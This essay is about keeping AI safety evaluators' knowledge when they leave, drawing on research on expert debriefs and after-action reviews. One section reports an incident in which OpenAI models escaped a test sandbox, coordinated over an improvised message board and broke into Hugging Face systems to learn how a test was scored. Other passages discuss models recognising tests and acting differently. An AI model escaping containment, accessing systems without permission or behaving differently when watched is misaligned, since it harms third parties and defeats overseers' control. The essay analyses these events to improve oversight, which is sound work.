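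Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and engineers and 18 per cent of them leave each year. Debriefing all 180 leavers would take about 10,600 hours, the work of roughly six full-time employees. Debriefing one in five would take just over one full-time employee. Finding the right interviewers may be harder, because the people who know enough to question a departing evaluator are likely to be busy testing the next model.

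It would take less staff time to start with a half-hour conversation between every technical leaver and a colleague who knows the work, and to hold full sessions only with those who turn out to know something important that is not on record. The short conversations would take 180 staff hours a year. One of them would probably have revealed the 340 crashes.

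## Can an interview reach judgement that experts cannot put into words?

An interview can reach some of this judgement if the interviewer asks about particular cases. Experts who explain their judgement in general terms tend to leave out most of their decisions and sometimes give the wrong reasons. When asked to go back through one hard case, they often recall signs that no textbook lists. Someone still has to check what they recall, and experts may not know everything that makes their work succeed.

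### People misreport their own reasons

The best-known evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own judgements is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

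Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation work out a plausible reason for such a choice and report that, rather than observing their own thinking. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students whose copies lacked it predicted much the same effect when they saw it afterwards.

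In that study, people's reports about themselves were no more accurate than other people's guesses about them. If the same is true of a departing expert, a debrief would record what any colleague could have guessed.

Pressing experts for an answer may not help. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had given them the idea. Maier had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint instead.

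People may also misremember what they thought when the interview takes place long after the decision. In a 1970 experiment, researchers asked people who had just changed their minds about a topic what they had thought a week earlier. They gave their new opinion and believed they had always held it. The evaluator in the invented example may likewise be sure that she distrusted her score from the start, even if she only began to doubt it last month. Her dated messages would be better evidence than her memory.

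Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. Their results therefore do not show that people are always wrong. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and a reanalysis of one related study found that people had some access to their reasons. The shoppers were also not experts and had little reason to care about the stockings.

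Their theory predicts that people will explain a judgement accurately when its real cause is easy to notice and seems a plausible reason for it. The evaluator's 340 crashes meet both conditions. Her sense that a model has recognised a test may depend on details she hardly notices, so her explanation of it deserves more suspicion.

### Comparing what experts say with what they do

Psychologists can check an expert's explanation against her decisions by a method called policy capturing. They give her many cases that differ in the same few features, record her judgement of each, and fit an equation such as

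J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + e

where J is her judgement, each x is a feature of the case, each b is the weight that best reproduces her judgements, and e is whatever the equation cannot explain. They then ask how much weight she thinks she gives each feature and compare the two sets of weights.

Suppose the evaluator rates 80 transcripts for signs that the model has recognised a test. She says 60 per cent of her judgement depends on how soon the model mentions rules, 30 per cent on how long it deliberates and 10 per cent on how polite it is. The weights fitted to her ratings are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. A successor who followed her explanation would look mainly for early mentions of rules, and would often rate new transcripts differently from her.

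In 1972, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues used this method with 13 stockbrokers. The longer a broker had been in business, the less accurately he described his own weights. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the most experienced employee may not give the best debrief. Studies of this kind also tend to find that people overstate the importance of minor features, while a few features account for most of their judgements.

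People seem to be better at recognising how they judge than at describing it. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found that many students could pick out the weights fitted to their own judgements from a set that included other people's. An interviewer could write two or three descriptions of how the evaluator reads transcripts and ask the evaluator which is closest.

### What surgeons leave out

Experts can also describe their work correctly but leave out the decisions they make. With practice, people make many decisions without thinking them through, and they forget that a beginner would need to be told about them. The educational psychologist Richard Clark, the medical educator Maura Sullivan and their colleagues measured how much surgeons leave out.

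In a 2012 study, ten trauma surgeons explained how to put a temporary tube into a damaged artery in the thigh. Four explained it from memory and omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. Five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, which made their accounts more complete. The tenth, chosen at random, was given a structured interview and produced a better account than the others. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, the study is stronger evidence of how much people omit than of how well the interview works.

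In a 2014 study, researchers filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps, which they had built from interviews with those three surgeons and three others.

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share that the teachers omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
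| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

When the same three surgeons were interviewed, they described an average of 44 per cent of the steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66 per cent afterwards. Prompting helped a good deal, but each surgeon still left out, on average, about a third of what the group as a whole knew.

Interviewing more people would fill some of the gaps. If each expert mentions 66 per cent of the steps and their omissions are unrelated, two experts will together mention 88 per cent (1 − 0.34²) and three will mention 96 per cent. The true figures are probably lower, because experts take many of the same steps for granted and so leave out the same ones. An AI developer may also have only one person who has ever run a particular test, which leaves no other expert to interview.

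### Going back through one hard case

The critical decision method is an interview technique that asks an expert to reconstruct a real event. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, who often insisted that they did not make decisions at all and simply did what the fire required. An interview usually covers one event, often takes about two hours, and has four stages:

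1. The interviewer and the expert choose a case. It should be one that was hard, in which the expert's own judgement made a difference. Routine cases tend to produce textbook answers.
2. They build a timeline. The expert tells the story, the interviewer repeats it back, and together they mark each point at which she noticed something, changed her mind or chose what to do.
3. The interviewer probes each of those points. What did she see? What did she expect to happen next? What else did she consider, and had the situation reminded her of an earlier one?
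4. The interviewer changes the case. What would a novice have missed? What would she have done if a particular sign had been absent?

An invented exchange with the evaluator shows why the case matters. The interviewer first asks how she can tell when a model has recognised a test. "You get a feel for it," she says. "It's a bit too well behaved." He asks what she means, and she says the model is careful and polite. He writes this down, though that description would fit almost any good transcript.

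He then asks about a time when she and a colleague disagreed about a run. She remembers one from March, in which the model tidied up a set of accounts without touching its error log. Her colleague saw nothing wrong with it. The interviewer opens the transcript and asks her to stop where she first felt uneasy. She stops well before the log appears, at a line where the model wrote that it would keep a full record of its changes. "Nobody asked it to," she says. He asks what she had expected at that point. "I expected it to just start working. Normally it opens the wrong folder, or it complains about the file names. This time it didn't complain about anything." He asks what someone in their first month would have noticed, and she says they would have noticed that it was doing a nice job.

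The interviewer now has two possible cues: an unprompted promise to keep records and an absence of complaints about messy files. The departing employee would probably not have listed the second, because it is something that did not happen. It also gives her successor a reason to be careful with the untidy folders, since a model would have no reason to complain about tidy ones.

This kind of interview avoids some of the trouble that Nisbett and Wilson found, because it asks mainly what happened and what the expert noticed, and leaves the question of what caused her judgement until later. The shoppers could presumably have said which pair of stockings was on the right, even though they did not know that its position had affected their choice. Similarly, the evaluator can point to the promise in the transcript even if she is wrong about how much it influenced her. Her colleagues can then search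 other runs for similar promises and see whether they predict anything.

### What nurses knew about sick babies

The strongest example of the method's success comes from intensive care units for newborns. Some experienced nurses could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but could not at first say how. In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method to take nurses back through cases they remembered.

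The nurses described 70 cues, of which 25 did not appear in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs that doctors look for in adults. For example, an adult with an infection may become irritable, while an infected premature baby may become unusually quiet. A nurse who relied on her experience with adults could mistake that quietness for a good sign.

More than a third of the cues were therefore new to the literature, and the nurses had been using them without being able to list them. This is good evidence that interviews can sometimes draw out an explanation from experts who say they cannot give one. It is weaker evidence that every cue was useful, because people are more likely to remember the occasions when their worries came true, and interviews about those occasions cannot establish how often healthy babies show the same signs.

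That difficulty arises with necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease in newborns. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, explains that all of the disease's early signs are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay, whether or not the baby has it. Expert nurses follow small changes over time and notice when several occur together. A new nurse with a list of the signs would raise many false alarms.

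The same would be true of a list from the evaluator. A model may promise to keep records for many reasons, and she may take the promise seriously only when she also sees other signs. If she worked through five or six transcripts, including some that did not worry her, the interviewer would learn more about these combinations than from one memorable case.

Few studies have tested the method in nursing. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review, found 11 articles describing 8 separate studies, 5 of which looked at the cues and other factors that nurses use.

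There is better evidence that interviews of this general kind can improve training. The critical decision method belongs to a family of techniques called cognitive task analysis, which investigate the thinking behind skilled work. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon compared training based on these techniques with training whose content came from other sources. They found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations for the training based on task analysis. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person who received it would do better than about 81 per cent of those who received the other kind.

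That is a large effect, but it came from fairly few studies and varied a great deal with the technique and setting, so one interview with one evaluator may not produce the same gain. Researchers can measure a gain only where they can tell good performance from bad, which is often hard to do with judgements about AI safety.

### When a description is not enough

Even a good description may not allow someone else to do the work. In the early 1970s, Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. He found none that had succeeded using written information alone. Every successful team had been in personal contact with people who had already built the laser. Contact with a go-between who knew about the laser but had not built one was not enough.

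An interviewer who turns the evaluator's answers into a guide is also a go-between, so the evaluator's successor should attend the interviews and preferably run the test alongside her before she leaves. Some of what the laser builders needed to know was simple once somebody had identified it. For instance, the wires connecting certain components had to be short, but early builders did not mention this because they did not realise it mattered.

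In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied a kind of judgement closer to the evaluator's by interviewing American weapons designers. The designers relied on large computer simulations that left out some of the physics, and they thought a simulation had done well if the energy released in a real explosion was within 25 per cent of its prediction. In the version of the study in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie includes in this judgement a feel for which parts of a simulation can be trusted. A safety evaluator needs much the same feel for her tests.

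One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". Designers said a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Younger designers learned by taking their simulation results to senior colleagues who had seen real tests. One interviewee counted only about 50 good designers in the United States in the late 1980s. If the designers were right about training, a few hours of interviews could preserve only a small part of what a newcomer learned in five to ten years.

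But they had reasons to emphasise how hard their work was to pass on. MacKenzie advises taking their testimony "with a pinch of salt", since some of it was part of a campaign against a complete ban on nuclear tests, and some may have been self-justification by people whose jobs were at risk. They also worked on sophisticated weapons in which a small change could cause a failure. Simpler bombs tolerate more variation, and whether designing them requires judgement is more debatable.

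The Soviet bomb project offers evidence that does not depend on the designers' opinions. In 1945, Soviet scientists received a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. They decided to copy it but did not test their version until 1949, so the copy took slightly longer than the original American project. According to their leader, Yuli Khariton, they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Much of the delay came from having to build an atomic industry, though, so missing judgement cannot explain all of it.

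Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, still depends on personal teaching. In the laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), the head of weapons research services stresses mentoring for lessons that "can't be found in manuals or databases". The laboratory also has an AI tool that searches more than two million documents. Building the tool's map of weapons concepts initially required interviewing experts. Language models now do much of that work by reading the documents, but they cannot extract lessons that nobody recorded.

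### Fogbank and the missing impurity

No interview can recover knowledge that the experts do not have. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, an American nuclear warhead. A factory in Tennessee made it until 1989. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided to make more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood production had retired or left.

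Engineers reconstructed the process from old records. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on an article published by Los Alamos, recounts that the result was purer than the original and lacked an impurity the material needed to work. The old process had left that impurity in the material, but the original makers had never documented it or controlled its amount because they did not know it mattered. Once the new team worked this out, they added the right amount in a separate step.

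NNSA spent $69 million on Fogbank production problems and finished its first refurbished warhead a year late. Lost knowledge was only part of the cause. The GAO also blamed an unrealistic construction schedule and criticised NNSA for not practising in a small pilot plant before full production.

An interviewer in 1989 could not have asked the makers to name the impurity, because they did not know it mattered. But he might have recorded exactly how they purified the material, including steps that seemed too ordinary to write down, and that record could have shown the later engineers where their own process differed. The evaluator likewise does not know that her untidy folders matter.

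An AI developer can deal with this more easily than a weapons factory could. It can keep an exact copy of the evaluator's test, including the folders, and run it alongside her successor's version on the next model. If the two versions give different rates of tampering, the team can put the old folders back into the new version one at a time until the difference disappears. An interview about the test would help them decide where to start, but they would need the copy to find what caused the difference.

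### How much of the evaluator's judgement would come out?

Safety judgement also depends on things besides cues, and an interview reaches some of these more easily than others.

Judging by the nurse study, the evaluator could probably identify many of the signs that make her uneasy if she had real transcripts in front of her. The surgeons' results suggest that she would still leave out a good part of what she knows, and Nisbett and Wilson's suggest that she would be wrong about the importance of some of what she does mention. Her successor would also need practice in noticing the same signs without help.

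Her memory of past anomalies should be easier to record, because a case-based interview is designed to collect events. The main danger is selection bias. An interviewer who asks only about warnings that proved right will make her instincts look better than they are, so he should also ask about her false alarms. For each event, he can look for a dated message or log that shows what she thought at the time.

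She can easily describe specific faults, like the one in her scoring script. But the weapons designers' experience suggests that her general sense of when a test is misleading is much harder to write down, particularly if the tests keep changing.

An interview can record what standard a departing evaluator's team applied in past decisions and which arguments persuaded them. Her answers to hypothetical questions about what standard she would apply next time are less reliable. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments showing that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. People who heard the experiments described in detail predicted that the presence of others would not affect their own behaviour. The evaluator may be equally mistaken about what she would accept with a launch two days away.

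An interview cannot pass on a departing expert's standing with her colleagues, but the interviewer could compile a record of her past warnings and what came of them. An executive who never met her might take her last warning seriously if he could see that she had been right about, for example, six problems out of eight.

### Some confident judgement may be wrong

All of this assumes that the judgement is worth keeping. In 2009 Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only when the work contains regular patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them from prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

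Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions fairly well. They see many babies, and a blood test or the baby's condition soon shows whether they were right. An AI evaluator quickly learns whether a session crashed but may never find out whether a model had recognised a test, so she can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

She may also see too few cases for anyone to tell skill from luck. Suppose an OpenAI tester predicted whether each of the five major GPT-4o updates in a year would cause trouble, and was right about four. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least four right 19 per cent of the time.

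New models make the problem worse, because a change in training can make an old cue useless. For example, if developers trained a model not to make unprompted promises, it would still recognise tests but would no longer show this sign of doing so. The nurses' cues should last much longer, because premature babies do not change from year to year.

An AI developer could test the evaluator's judgement before trying to preserve it. Her colleagues could take 40 transcripts, half of them from runs in which they had told the model it was being tested, remove every mention of this, and ask her to pick out those runs. If she classified at least 30 transcripts correctly, that would be strong evidence of skill, because someone guessing would do so about once in a thousand attempts. If she got 22 right, the team would have little reason to teach her method, because someone guessing would do at least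 that well almost a third of the time.

The test would be imperfect because a model that has been told about a test may behave differently from one that has worked it out for itself. But it would take only a few hours and would give her successor better evidence than her confidence. Her colleagues should keep the 40 transcripts and the answers so that the successor can practise on them. When a new model arrives, the team can make a fresh set and check whether the cues still work.

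## Do reviews during the work save more than a debrief at the end?

Reviews during the work probably save more knowledge than a debrief at the end, because colleagues hear about a problem while they can still fix it, and several people then know about it when one of them resigns. The evidence for this is indirect. Many studies have found that people who take part in an after-action review do better afterwards, but not that the notes help someone who was absent, as a departing employee's successor usually was.

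### Four questions and no blame

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s for combat training. Before that, an officer or umpire usually told the soldiers what they had done wrong. In a review, a facilitator instead takes them through four questions: what did we plan to do, what happened, why, and what should we do differently next time? Everyone who took part attends, whatever their rank, because each person saw a different part of the exercise. For example, a commander may think a platoon ignored an order when its radio operator knows the order never arrived.

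Commanders are not supposed to punish or grade anyone for what they admit in a review. According to research on staff appraisal, people who expect punishment become defensive and share less information. The evaluator in the invented example knew that her scoring script counted crashes as honest behaviour. She would be more likely to say so if she expected her colleagues to ask how the team could catch such faults earlier, rather than why she had left the fault in place.

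People find it harder to set rank aside in a review than the rules suggest. *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths* (Seelandt, Walker and Kolbe, 2021) reports interviews with 37 clinicians, researchers and administrators about the reviews that hospital teams hold after treating a patient. Of the answers about who had the most influence on what people discussed, 49 per cent named senior staff or physicians, and only 3 per cent said that everybody had influence. A new evaluator at an AI developer might likewise keep quiet about her doubts about a result that the head of her team had just praised.

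Seelandt and colleagues also found that some people thought reviews were only for disasters. If the evaluator's team had thought so, it would have missed her problem, because her false score of 0.5 per cent looked like good news. To catch the problem, the team would have had to review its successes too.

### What the studies measured

In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with 2,136 participants, that compared performance with and without a debrief. The average gain was 0.67 standard deviations, which they describe as an improvement of about 25 per cent. That percentage appears to describe a change in rank. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person who had a debrief would do better than 75 per cent of those who did not, up from 50 per cent without it. It doesn't mean that people made 25 per cent fewer mistakes.

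A larger 2021 meta-analysis by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur covered 61 studies and found a gain of 0.79 standard deviations. On the same assumption, the average participant would do better than about 79 per cent of people who had no review.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar gains for teams and individuals, for medical and other work, and for simulated and real tasks. The gains were larger when the discussion and the measurement matched, for example when a team discussed its teamwork and researchers then measured the whole team's performance. A facilitator and a structured agenda also seemed to help, but the evidence was weaker.

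These studies measured how well the participants themselves performed later, mostly in training. An exit debrief has to help a successor, who may have been working elsewhere when the events happened. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants helped to work out the lessons, talked about specific events, aimed to improve and had more than one source of information. This definition excludes much of what a successor would receive. A study of people reading exit reports would not have qualified, because just reading another person's conclusions is passive learning.

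The evaluator's successor could meet most of these conditions by attending the debrief and working through transcripts with her, but a successor who arrives three months later has only the notes.

An AI developer could run a small experiment to find out whether such notes help. It could give ten evaluators the notes from another team's review along with the usual documents, give ten others only the documents, and compare how many planted faults each group finds. Twenty people would be too few to detect a small benefit, but might be enough to detect one as large as those in the meta-analyses.

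Reviews can also preserve knowledge even if nobody reads the notes. If the evaluator had told seven colleagues about the 340 crashes at a review, that knowledge would have outlasted her departure for as long as any of them stayed and remembered it.

### Engineers who rarely hold reviews

For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers who write spacecraft software at a national space research centre, in a department that supports about 15 missions. None described a formal process for learning from failures, and all ten said that the same kinds of problem kept coming back. Eight said that each engineer decided whether to document a lesson. One recalled a fault that returned after people had forgotten discussing it five months earlier.

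The engineers went to one colleague with more than 20 years' experience when they got stuck. He had written up lessons on an internal wiki and prepared questionnaires for reviewing failures, but nobody else in the study mentioned the questionnaires. An exit debrief with him would be worthwhile, but it would come too late to prevent the old mistakes his colleagues were already repeating while he was still there to ask.

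Anandayuvaraj and colleagues name turnover as one reason the centre lost knowledge of its failures, along with poor documentation and lack of time. The study covers one department, and two of the ten interviewees were co-authors who had also suggested whom to interview. Five further interviews, with people from four other organisations doing high-risk work, had similar findings. If an AI developer lets its staff decide when to hold reviews, they will probably hold few of them.

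### How OpenAI reviewed the Hugging Face incident

AI developers investigate serious failures and sometimes publish the results, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI's longest published review covers a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face.

OpenAI led the investigation and asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the work. The company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

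Some staff had seen warning signs well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says that on 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert, traced it to similar behaviour in a cybersecurity test, and advised that the test did not have to stop. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not realise what the messages between models meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the models broke into Hugging Face within a week.

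No one had to resign for this to happen. One team had seen something that another team needed to know, a problem that Collins would call mismatched saliences. An exit debrief months later could not have helped, but a short review in late May might have if someone responsible for security had attended.

Sharing a warning does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives because they thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible. If that account is right, those employees had already passed on what they knew but lacked enough standing to change the decision.

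OpenAI's published review explains what the models did much better than what its staff were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains essentially no employee reasoning. For example, the review includes the on-call advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it. The staff may have trusted the isolation to hold, or they may have seen so much odd behaviour in tests that this looked routine. Their successors would need to know which, because each calls for a different remedy. In August, OpenAI was still carrying out a separate review of how it responds to such incidents.

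In the meantime, OpenAI has replaced some of that judgement with a rule that a new employee can follow on their first night on call. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, the company now expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent two of its staff and one person from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having AI systems read them, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They concluded that the models had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

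Even with so many transcripts, the investigators misunderstood some basic facts. They thought a label in the models' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name one model had given itself. A successor with a full archive but nobody to ask could make a similar mistake and never discover it.

METR did not examine how OpenAI's staff had responded. The scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. In July, it had called for broader inquiries in which, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers could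 interview staff and run the models involved. But that proposal focused mainly on why models misbehave, so investigators could follow it closely and still not ask why the on-call staff let the test continue.

About five weeks after the reports came out, OpenAI dismissed two people who had worked on its investigation. The company did not link the dismissals to the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

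### Spreading knowledge before anyone resigns

An AI developer can also spread knowledge through how it organises ordinary work. The table compares how much staff time several methods would probably take for a team of eight that loses 18 per cent of its members a year, or 1.44 people on average. All the arrangements are assumptions, and the figure for the debrief is the earlier estimate of 59 staff hours.

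| Method | Knowledge it carries best | Assumed arrangement | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit debrief | Known faults, past events and some cues | 59 hours per leaver | 85 |
| After-action reviews | Recent faults and the team's shared standards | Nine people for an hour each month, plus two hours of writing | 132 |
| Decision records | Reasons that people can state | Two half-hour notes a week | 52 |
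| Logbook | Events, and details nobody knows are important | 15 minutes on each of 220 working days | 55 |
| Second person on each critical task | Skill in reading evidence, as well as known faults | Eight tasks, 40 hours each | 320 |
| Overlap with a successor | Skill in reading evidence, and shared standards | 80 hours per leaver | 115 |
| Rotation | Shared standards, carried between teams | Two moves a year, 80 hours of lost work each | 160 |
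| Paid consultation | Answers to questions nobody thought to ask earlier | Ten hours per leaver | 14 |

A decision record is a short note of what people decided, which options they rejected and why. Software teams often keep them for design choices. They preserve relational tacit knowledge, the kind a person could explain if she took the trouble, before hindsight can change her memory. If the on-call staff had written two sentences on 27 June, a successor would have known why they let the test continue. The support for these records is mainly engineers' experience with them. The space centre's patchy wiki suggests that people will not keep them up unless doing so is part of their job.

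A logbook needs less judgement about what to include, because people write down what they did before they know whether it mattered. Meta published one in 2022 for its language model OPT-175B. Engineers used it to record hardware failures, settings changes and restarts during about two months of training. It shows that a busy team can keep such a log, but not that the log helped anyone who joined later make better decisions. An automatic log of the files in each test would also record the evaluator's untidy folders.

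Training a second person for each critical task costs the most on these assumptions, but it gives the best protection against a single resignation. If each person has an 18 per cent chance of leaving within a year, the chance of losing both is 0.18², or about 3 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, but people on safety teams sometimes leave together, which makes losing both more likely. In a year like the one Kokotajlo described at OpenAI, when 47 per cent of the safety group left, the chance of losing both would be at least 22 per cent.

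The second person has to run the test now and then, since watching someone else do it gives little practice. Production recovered quickly after strikes at aircraft makers when supervisors who knew the work had kept it going, which is some evidence that this kind of cover works. A 2009 meta-analysis by Jo Hannay and colleagues found that programming in pairs slightly improved the quality of the work but took more hours in total. It did not examine what happened when one of the pair left.

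Overlap with a successor suits skills that are hard to describe. The Glasgow physicists needed a week beside a Moscow colleague to measure their sapphire, and the engineer at the Sequoyah nuclear plant needed more than two years with a replacement. Both are single cases without a comparison group. A company can seldom hire anyone within two weeks' notice, so the successor usually has to be a current colleague, and it would have been better to start training that colleague months earlier.

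Rotating staff between teams spreads collective tacit knowledge, such as how hard a team tries to make a model misbehave before trusting a low score. But every move takes someone away from work they have practised, as happened at Lockheed under the union's job-change rules. Frequent rotation makes little sense at a company where half the researchers have been there for less than a year.

Paid consultation is cheap and can answer questions that come up only later, for instance when the next model gets a strange result on the evaluator's test. But it depends on her goodwill, and her new employer may not allow it. The evidence for it is indirect. The study of scientists who died suddenly suggests that reading a colleague's papers does not replace being able to ask them questions. Ten hours of phone calls would also replace only a small part of a close collaboration.

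A developer short of money could sensibly start with logs and decision records, hold a review after every major test whether or not the result was good, and train a second person only for tests that could affect a release. On the same assumptions, training a second person for two of the eight tasks would bring the total to about 320 hours a year, or 40 hours per team member.

### What a final debrief can still add

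Someone who is leaving no longer needs her manager's approval for a promotion or a place on the next project, so she may be willing to say that the team's reviews always avoided a certain subject, or that she stopped raising a concern because nobody responded. An interviewer should ask directly, for example, "What did you never bring up in our reviews?" Some people will still be guarded because they want a good reference.

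In a debrief, a departing employee can also look back over her whole time at the company, whereas each review covers one event. Suppose she had tested four models in 18 months, and the share of runs that crashed had risen from 4 per cent to 15, then 40, then 85. After each test, the team might have blamed server problems that month and decided to tolerate the crashes. Someone who had run all four tests could see that the fault was getting worse, and that her colleagues had gradually come to accept a score based on very few completed runs.

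Some of what a departing employee knows never led to an event that anyone could review. She may remember a test she wanted to build but had no time for, or a reassuring result that several teams cited but nobody had replicated. If her debrief reveals a serious fault that a year of reviews missed, her manager should also find out why and change what the team asks in future reviews.

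## What do secrecy, law and distrust do to a debrief?

Secrecy limits who may hear a departing employee's answers, and the risk of a lawsuit gives both her and the company a reason to keep those answers vague. An AI developer can remove many of these obstacles by making arrangements before anyone resigns. Distrust is harder to remove, because staff judge a company's promises by what happened to colleagues who spoke freely.

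### The day she resigns

If the evaluator tells her manager that she is joining a rival, the company may cut off her access the same day so that she can't copy files. She could still describe the 340 crashes from memory, but a case-based interview depends on real transcripts, which she could no longer open. She also couldn't look up her old messages to check when she began to doubt the score.

Some people leave without notice. In January 2026, three founding team members of Thinking Machines Lab were returning to OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that Mira Murati, who runs Thinking Machines, told staff the startup had fired one of them.

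Developers have reason to worry about what departing staff take with them. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying trade secrets before he took a job at OpenAI, and it sued OpenAI the next month. But a developer can cut off the evaluator's access and still debrief her. An interviewer could open the transcripts on his own computer while she sat beside him. She would mostly see things she already knew, and would have no chance to copy them.

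The recording may worry her more. If she describes six techniques that her employer regards as secret, its lawyers could later use the recording to show what she knew when she joined the rival, so she has good reason to keep her answers short. The company could promise in writing not to use the debrief against her unless she admits to deliberate theft. It could also leave questions about laptops and files to the personnel department's exit interview, to keep any investigation of her separate from the conversation about her work.

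Google DeepMind's long, paid non-compete periods would give a successor time to try running a test, get stuck, and ask the person who left. OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily do the same in California, where both are based, because the state refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete clauses against employees. Long leave may also make a researcher less willing to help, since DeepMind is keeping her from a new job, and what she knows about its current models will soon be out of date. DeepMind could shorten the leave of people who cooperate, but they might then say whatever would end the interviews soonest.

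### When the interviewer has no clearance

AI developers also keep secrets from their own staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted some projects to small groups known as tents. People working on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague was in the same tent before discussing it. If the evaluator's doubt is about an unreleased model and her interviewer isn't in that model's tent, she has to either leave out her reasons or break the rules.

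Suppose that 40 people at a developer know enough about evaluations to question a departing employee, and that a quarter of them are cleared for each of the two secret projects she worked on. If the clearances were unrelated, only two or three people could hear everything she knew. Clearances usually overlap, so the actual number would be higher. But those people would probably be close colleagues who share her habits and wouldn't think to ask about her untidy folders.

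The company could give an interviewer clearance for the length of the debrief, or it could hold a separate session for each project, at the risk of missing a fault that affects more than one project's tests. In either case, the interviewer should note each point where the departing employee stopped for reasons of secrecy, so that someone with clearance can ask her about it before she leaves.

### What legal privilege covers

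A debrief produces a record that others may demand. If a user sues over harm that a model caused, the user's lawyers can ask for relevant documents, and regulators often have similar powers. A note that an evaluator called the score false before the release would help them greatly.

Companies sometimes try to prevent this by having a lawyer run the interview. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential conversations held to obtain legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that this can include interviews in which a company's lawyers question ordinary employees. But the privilege protects only the conversation, so the other side could still call the evaluator as a witness and ask her how the script counted crashes. The privilege belongs to the company, which can give the notes to a prosecutor without her consent. Lawyers normally warn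 employees about this before the interview, which can discourage them from speaking freely.

An interview held to train a successor is not a request for legal advice, even if a lawyer attends. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit, but not records they would have made anyway. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One claimed this protection for a report by the security company Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, largely because Mandiant would have done much the same work without a lawsuit. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees and four regulators.

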